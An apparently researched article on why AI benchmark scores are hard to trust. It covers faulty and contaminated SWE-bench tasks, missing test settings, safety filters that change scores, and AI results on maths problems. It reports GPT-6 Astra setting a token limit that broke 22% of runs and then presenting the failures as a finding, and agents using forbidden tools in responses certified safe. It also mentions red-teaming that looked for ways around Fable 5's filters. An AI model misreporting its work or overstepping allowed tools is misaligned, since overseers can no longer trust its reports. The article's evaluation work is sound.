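The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists 850 from Django, a framework for building websites. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A developer later resolved it by changing the project's code, and added tests for the change.

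A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. When the model has finished its patch (its change to the code), the harness runs the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The rest are regression tests, which passed before and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

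OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example of a good task, from the algebra library SymPy. A user reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The error message showed that the function had used a variable before giving it a value. A model has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value for this input, and fix the code. The hidden test runs kernS on the same input and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). The test fails on the old code because the function crashes, and it passes with any correct patch. The model gets credit if the regression tests pass too.

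Other tasks in the original set were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that one of its tools accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test required the tool to print a warning about the setting, in wording that the project's developers had settled on in a later discussion the model had no access to.

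To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The final 500 came from the remainder and were mostly small jobs. The developers estimated that 196 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

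GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose when comparing tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned even then that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public code.

### Scores that weren't comparable

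By 2025, developers' scores on SWE-bench Verified were not always comparable. Some developers left out tasks. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical difficulties with the rest. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks has solved 334, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the other 23. Epoch AI uses the 484 tasks that work on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

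In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, or 70.3% with extra computation. For the higher score, the model wrote several patches for each task. The harness discarded those that failed the project's existing regression tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest. Anthropic also left out 11 tasks that didn't work on its systems. The model scored 63.7% on the remaining 489 without this selection, so leaving out tasks accounts for 1.4 points of the increase and choosing among patches for 6.6.

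The harness could matter even more. Epoch AI found that changing it moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. SWE-bench's public leaderboard ranks simple agents alongside elaborate systems that write and review several patches, so its owners added a separate ranking in which every model uses the same small harness. They tested the latest models this way in February 2026, and Willison welcomed the results because they weren't self-reported by the labs.

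### Faulty tests

The best reported score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from faults in the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 23 February 2026, reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

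They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. The tests for one task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, require a function named get_annotation because the original developer chose that name, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. In 26 others, the tests covered features that weren't in the issue. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three issues with one change, and the task describes only one of them but tests for all three. The remaining seven had other faults.

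The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the 138 tasks from those that models often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because models usually pass tasks whose tests are too lenient, so few of those would have been among the 138.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. That estimate relied on the 2024 screening and on approval of the original fixes by each project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. But approving a fix doesn't involve checking whether its tests would also accept a different one. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

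OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticize the benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the 80.9% score. But OpenAI identified the tasks in its examples and published some of the test code, so anyone can check the examples.

### Signs of contamination

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a setting called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's private reasoning included statements that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

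OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the correct patch and the tests, and 15 turns to get each model to reveal details that model hadn't been given. One AI judge rated how much the replies revealed. For the replies that revealed the most, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself.

All three models had memorized parts of the benchmark. After a hint about a Django issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition the original developer had added. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and the correct patch from the task's ID alone.

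OpenAI said that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but didn't publish the size of the effect or how many tasks each model recognized. The examples don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the benchmark. A model could have learned the fixes from the projects' own code, which is public and widely used for training.

### How memory gets a model past a faulty test

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks by ordinary programming, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that remembers the original fixes can do better. Let f be the share of faulty tasks, a the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and m the share of faulty tasks that it passes through memory or a lucky guess. Its score is

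(1 − f)a + fm.

With f = 0.164 and a = 0.95, a model that passes none of the faulty tasks scores 79.4%. If it passes half of them, it scores 87.6%, although it is no better at the sound tasks. (Memory can help with those too, which would raise a.)

Scores have since gone well above 83.6%. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's Benchmarks Are Self-Reported, Epoch AI's Evaluation Is Pending* (2026) reports Anthropic's June 2026 figure for Claude Fable 5 as 95.5%. At that score the model failed only about 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of these may have been very hard but not impossible, since a capable model can sometimes guess what a project's developers would want. The score alone doesn't show how many the model passed by guessing and how many it passed from memory.

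A benchmark with scores this high is also close to saturation. At a score of 95.5%, the standard error on 500 tasks is 0.9 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Large differences in score are more informative. The faulty tasks can account for at most 16.4 points of any increase, and by the time of the audit the best score was almost 48 points above GPT-4o's 33.2% in 2024. Tests that reject unusual solutions lower every model's score, so they don't necessarily change the ranking. Contamination is more likely to change it, because one model may have memorized more than another.

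### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks from public and private code. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete patch. By June 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

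OpenAI later audited this benchmark as well. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken.

Even by the lower count, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It may have memorized the solutions, but some of the tests were also too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could succeed.

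Both benchmarks reuse tests that developers wrote for their own projects. Those developers only needed to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to make their tests accept every other good solution.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A patch can pass all its tests and still be unusable because it is badly organized or ignores the project's conventions. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't properly fix the problem.

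Maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of the original human fixes, even though their projects had once approved all of them. Adjusted for this, the models' scores averaged 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so better instructions or feedback might close much of the gap.

The maintainers accepted more patches from newer models than from older ones, though the acceptance rate probably rose more slowly than the test scores. Rising scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore reflected some real improvement in the models' ability to write usable code, at least up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the experiment.

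### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, the benchmark on which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction, applies a maintainer's standard directly. The coding company Cognition released it in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

Every task has a list of weighted criteria, which can include things like readability. Some are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would insist on them, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. A patch that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points on the whole list. If the model wrote tests, the harness runs them on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. If a good patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language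 model can adapt the benchmark's tests to it, which avoids the problem in the Pylint task. A language model also grades code style.

One task asks for a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long message but printed the other lines directly. The output is the same either way, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the patch fails a blocking criterion. The objection is sensible, though another maintainer might have accepted the patch and asked for a correction later.

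Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, according to Tech Jack Solutions, compared with 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierCode tasks are both harder and more strictly graded, so the gap doesn't measure code quality alone.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, introduced a more demanding version of the benchmark. It covers 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the model should fix both. FrontierCode also penalizes unrelated changes, so a model has to decide which unrequested changes a maintainer would consider part of the job.

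| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The new version separates these models much better, with scores spanning 28 points instead of 11. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison and 3.6 points above Opus 5.5. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size on a benchmark with 150 tasks, as the first version had.

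Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, also makes SWE-2, one of the models in the table. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's 50.0% on version 1.1 as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third place among the eight models to sixth.

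The result is probably due to the new tasks being harder for all but the strongest models, rather than to Cognition tuning SWE-2 to the older version of its own benchmark. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, so tuning would probably have given SWE-2 a larger lead over Kimi K3 on the older version, but the lead is about 6 points on both. Cognition also published the result itself, although it was bad publicity for SWE-2.

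Outsiders can do little to check the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info" and takes its results from Cognition, which ran the models in several harnesses. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so nobody else can audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark's faults were found partly because its tasks and tests were public.

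## Outsiders trying to reproduce scores: GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5

To check a published score, an outsider needs the benchmark's tasks, the settings behind the score, and access to the same model. Most published results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, omit basic settings. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters blocked some test questions, and the ARC Prize Foundation was unwilling to send its private questions because of a new rule on storing data.

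### Missing settings in 202 of 213 results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of AI test results from leaderboards, developers and independent evaluators. In June 2026, it had 213 results for GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks, including 27 results from OpenAI. The temperature, the token limit or both were missing from 202 results (95%). The other 11 may also be hard to repeat, because Reuel and colleagues didn't count reasoning effort among the minimum settings to report.

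Some of these gaps may come from the database itself. It collects many results automatically from other sites, so it could miss a setting that a developer gave in a footnote. It also lists OpenAI as the only source of a FrontierMath score for GPT-5, although Epoch AI has tested at least one version of the model on that benchmark.

The missing settings make it hard to explain why scores disagree. Three organizations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their scores ranged from 84.7%, from the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, from Artificial Analysis. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap of 71 problems, since the standard error of the lower score is only about 1.6 points. Reuel and colleagues suspect differences in setup, but readers can't tell whether the testers used different reasoning effort, token limits or versions of GPT-5. Elsewhere, their paper gives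 the Artificial Analysis score as 99.4%.

Across the 5,816 models in the database, 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting. Both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. In those cases, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. On the academic test MMLU-Pro, for example, one organization gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

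### How each setting can move a score

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a number z. The probability of choosing token i is

e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates and their numbers differ by 2. The model picks the likelier one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98% of the time at 0.5. If a solution has ten such steps and the likelier token is right at each, the model gets all ten right 28% of the time at the higher temperature and 83% at the lower one. But when the likelier token is wrong, a low temperature makes the model repeat the mistake on nearly every attempt.

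The token limit caps how much a model can write, usually including its private reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before it answers normally gets no credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models' abilities. At that rate, a model that is right 95% of the time when it finishes would score only 74%.

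The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) found in *Rollout Cards* that some Mistral models scored up to 24.6 points higher on MMLU with the best prompt template than with the worst. An older Meta model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7% on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another. The weights were identical, but the programs worded the prompts differently and used different methods to find the answer in the model's reply.

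The same model outputs can receive different scores depending on how they are graded. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and found a success rate of 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On a test of customer-service agents, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Testers also have to decide how to score runs that crash. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 10 runs crash and it solves 63 of the other 90. Its score is 70% if the tester leaves out the crashed runs and 63% if the tester counts them as failures. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular software projects for training and testing models. Most dropped the failed runs, and none reported how many there were beside the score.

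### Claude Fable 5's filters

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request and flag those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as apparent attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can then answer in Fable 5's place.

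In its launch post, Anthropic said that the model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper. The company was also no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. Without special training, the model had outperformed specialized systems at predicting how genetic changes affect a virus's outer shell. That ability is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic accepted that the filters would stop some harmless requests so it could release the model sooner.

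The filters made it hard for evaluators to tell which model they were testing. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the change only in a separate log entry. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

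| Test | Share of tasks affected | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | 64.9 | None given |
| Vals Index | Not given | 75.14% | 74.92%, with refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | At least 38% | 93.18% | 55.56%, with refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks Fable 5 did alone |

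Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, published scores under both rules. The choice of rule made almost no difference to its overall index but moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 38% in the table comes from Fable 5's two GPQA Diamond scores, which differ by 37.6 points. That gap consists entirely of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and more if Opus 4.8 got any of the refused ones wrong.

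A research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, runs Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, according to The College Fix. On the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8%. Fable 5's pass rate fell to 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. If those tasks made up 35% of the total, the combined score should be about 21%, but the reported score is 22.0%, so the evaluators may have weighted the tasks differently.

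Anthropic said that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. The rate was higher in most of these tests, probably because they include more science than most customers ask about. The score with Opus 4.8's answers is a reasonable guide for customers who enable the switch, and the score with refusals is the right one for those who don't. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would have answered the blocked questions. Independent evaluators could have learned that by testing Mythos 5, but they had no access to it.

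### A rule that exposed private questions

Anthropic also began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers for 30 days. It said this would help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find harmless questions that the filters had blocked. It promised to record every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests on these terms because doing so would have exposed its private test set. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Epoch AI did test Fable 5 on FrontierMath, whose problems are also mostly private. It is unclear whether Epoch AI accepted the storage rule or Anthropic made an exception. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the hardest tier, in tests that used Epoch AI's own harness and maximum reasoning effort.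 Mathematics isn't one of the subjects the filters cover.

Anthropic later suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it. The filters still affected comparisons in September, when OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra was missing life-science scores because of them. By November, the ARC Prize Foundation had published a score for Fable 5.2, so it had presumably found an acceptable way to test Anthropic's newer models.

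### Developers' GPQA scores mostly hold up

When outsiders can run a simple test, they usually get about the same score as the developer. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for eight models, the best it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
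| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was within 3 points, even though the company had advertised a different version's rating on Chatbot Arena. Mistral had published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed.

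The comparison could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points away to count as significantly different. Most of that error comes from which 198 questions are in the benchmark. If the developers used the same questions, this part of the error doesn't apply, and some of the smaller differences may be real effects of the settings. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but chance alone would produce at least six about 14% of the time. The average difference was 0.7 points, so any general exaggeration was small.

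The sample also leaves out a known exception, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores differed by 10 points. The sample's only Anthropic model is Opus 4.1. A sample with one model per developer can't show how common such exceptions are.

GPQA is also unusually easy to repeat because a tester only has to send a question and read which of four letters the model chose. Tests of agents involve many more choices. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives agents paid freelance projects such as architecture and video work, and people compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects.

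To get that result, the testers gave Fable 5 a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, according to The Decoder. They also had a second agent criticize each draft so that the first could revise it. Another team could easily get a different score by leaving out the critic or allowing only two hours. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, every agent result lacked a description of the test plan and its limits, so outsiders might be unable to match even honestly reported scores.

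### Index scores and real work

A score that outsiders can reproduce may still be a poor guide to how well a model does a job. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and uses overlapping results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI says that some of the scores, mostly on older benchmarks, come from developers' own reports.

The index can hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A model's index score can also change after the model is released. By late October, Astra had 169 and Fable 5.1 had 166, presumably because Epoch AI had added or revised results.

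Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October trial with 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

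Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result the models produced. Fable 5.1, for example, made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement.

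In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard for employees. That month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. The saving would be smaller if an employee had to find and fix the model's mistakes.

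A trial of 11 tasks is too small to rank models that are close together. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points. A lead would need to be about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI's tasks also all come from one organization. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November on a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, still thought the model was bad at software engineering.

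Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects what "no model met the standard" means. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will continue to fail the trial even as they take over more of the work.

### Reporting standards and shared records

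Developers could make scores easier to check by publishing the same details every time. A standard called STREAM lists what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which they use to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Up to 23 requirements apply to each test, covering details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and how people performed.

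Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the requirements were fully met by at least one card for some test, and another eight were partly met. No card met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance from the model, and saying what evidence would overturn the conclusions. Reports on individual tests met far fewer requirements: for its best-documented test, Google met at most 5 of 19 even partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 11 of 20 for OpenAI.

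A missing explanation can mislead readers. For example, OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a virology test on which they had to choose one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's creators later recommended a harder version that requires finding every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers couldn't have known that the easier format might not show the newer model's improvement.

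Reed and colleagues chose companies that had voluntarily committed to test for these risks and whose system cards were among the most detailed available, so many others would probably do worse. All three cards they reviewed predate STREAM, so the review can't show whether developers follow it.

For agents, Masters and colleagues propose that testers publish a record of each run, including what the agent did, what happened in response and whether the run failed, along with the rules used to turn those records into a score. Others could then apply different rules without paying to run the model again. When they reanalysed one set of public records, Masters and colleagues found that agents had used forbidden tools in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe.

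They have published 21 sets of records in this format. Because complete records can reveal a benchmark's questions, the format lets testers withhold parts if they say what is missing. Epoch AI puts its public test logs behind a CAPTCHA, which stops automated programs from collecting the questions as training data. For FrontierMath, it shows only the logs for public problems.

Developers can also let outsiders test a model before its release, so that the first customers have independent results when deciding whether to use it. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic let Artificial Analysis run its index and gave the UK AI Security Institute a short period to look for ways around the filters. The institute made progress towards a method that would work on many kinds of request. But the developer decides who gets early access and for how long. It may also change the model before release, as OpenAI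 did with o3, so evaluators need to repeat their tests after the launch.

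## Contests and open problems as milestones: from the 2025 Olympiad to the 2026 proofs

Developers can't choose the problems in a public contest, and nobody outside the organizing committee sees them in advance. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, to show how well their models could reason. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing hundreds of results that no mathematician had proved before.

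### Two gold-medal scores

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, which students work on in two sessions of four and a half hours. They must write full proofs, so graders judge the argument as well as the answer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold that year. Both models solved the first five problems but not the sixth.

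Google DeepMind gave its proofs to the coordinators who grade the students, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists grade its model's proofs and counted a score only when all three agreed. This score was therefore first-party, but OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check the grading.

Both companies kept to the students' time limit and had their models write ordinary prose proofs. OpenAI said its model had no internet access or other tools. Its team told Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, that it had relied on general-purpose methods. The firm's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a final two-month sprint by three researchers. Google DeepMind prepared its model more specifically for the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the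 company as saying it gave Gemini extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. Students also prepare with past problems, usually for years.

The time limit doesn't make the comparison with students equal, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, as Anthropic could on its hiring exam. The IMO said it couldn't verify how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped, but that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. The same blog post reports that Grok 4, which customers could already use, scored 11.9%, or about 5 points out of 42. The two gold-medal systems were therefore far ahead of at least one leading product.

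OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. One IMO coordinator said the organizers had asked AI companies to wait a week so that the students could enjoy the attention. OpenAI replied that an organizer had asked it to wait only until the ceremony was over. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company had waited for the official grading. The dispute was more about courtesy than evidence, but because OpenAI announced first, most people first heard of the milestone from a company that had arranged its own grading.

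### A live contest that OpenAI lost

OpenAI had less control over its result at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo the same month. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invited twelve of its top-ranked programmers to spend ten hours on a single optimization problem with no known best answer. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, won with a score about 9.5% higher than that of the model, which came second.

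People knew before the contest that OpenAI had entered, so it couldn't have hidden a bad result. A company that tests a model privately on the Olympiad problems can say nothing if the model fails. A score from an entry announced beforehand is therefore better evidence than a score revealed only afterwards, even if it is lower.

A single contest problem still isn't enough to show whether people or models are better at this kind of programming. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular four-hour contests against about 800 people, few of whom were as strong as the Tokyo finalists.

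### A correct answer and a new one

The organizers of a mathematics contest already know how to solve its problems, so a model that solves one shows skill but adds nothing to mathematics. Solving an open problem is more impressive, but someone has to establish that nobody has solved it already.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly claimed on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. These are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which Thomas Bloom lists on a public website. According to Live in the Future (2026), Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Weil deleted the post.

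Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The answers GPT-5 found were apparently correct, and finding them was useful, since even Bloom had missed them. But the model found them by searching the literature, and Weil's post credited it with proving theorems, which is a different and harder skill.

By January 2026, models had also begun to produce some new solutions. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that several Erdős problems had moved from open to solved with credit to AI. The AI had made progress by itself on some and helped with others by finding earlier research.

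In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Erdős believed that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows barely faster than n. This time, Bloom was among the mathematicians who signed a companion paper endorsing the proof.

The model was unreleased, but the mathematician Xiao Ma soon got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could buy. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes Ma's result and suggests that OpenAI's success may have come partly from asking the right question in the right way, and not from a more capable model. That is possible, but Ma had an advantage, because by then it was known that the conjecture was false and that a model could show it. This was a large hint on a problem where people had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture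 true.

### What Lean checks

A long proof can take specialists months to check, so since August 2026 OpenAI has published many of its results with versions in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms of mathematics, from definitions or from theorems it has already checked. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, which shows whether the author has added an extra assumption.

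This check is stronger evidence of whether a proof is valid than any benchmark score in the earlier cases, because outsiders can run it themselves without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the announced claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They might write that, for every number N, there are primes p and q larger than N whose difference is at most 2. But this statement allows p and q to be the same prime. Lean would accept a very short proof based on the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and that proof wouldn't show anything about twin primes.

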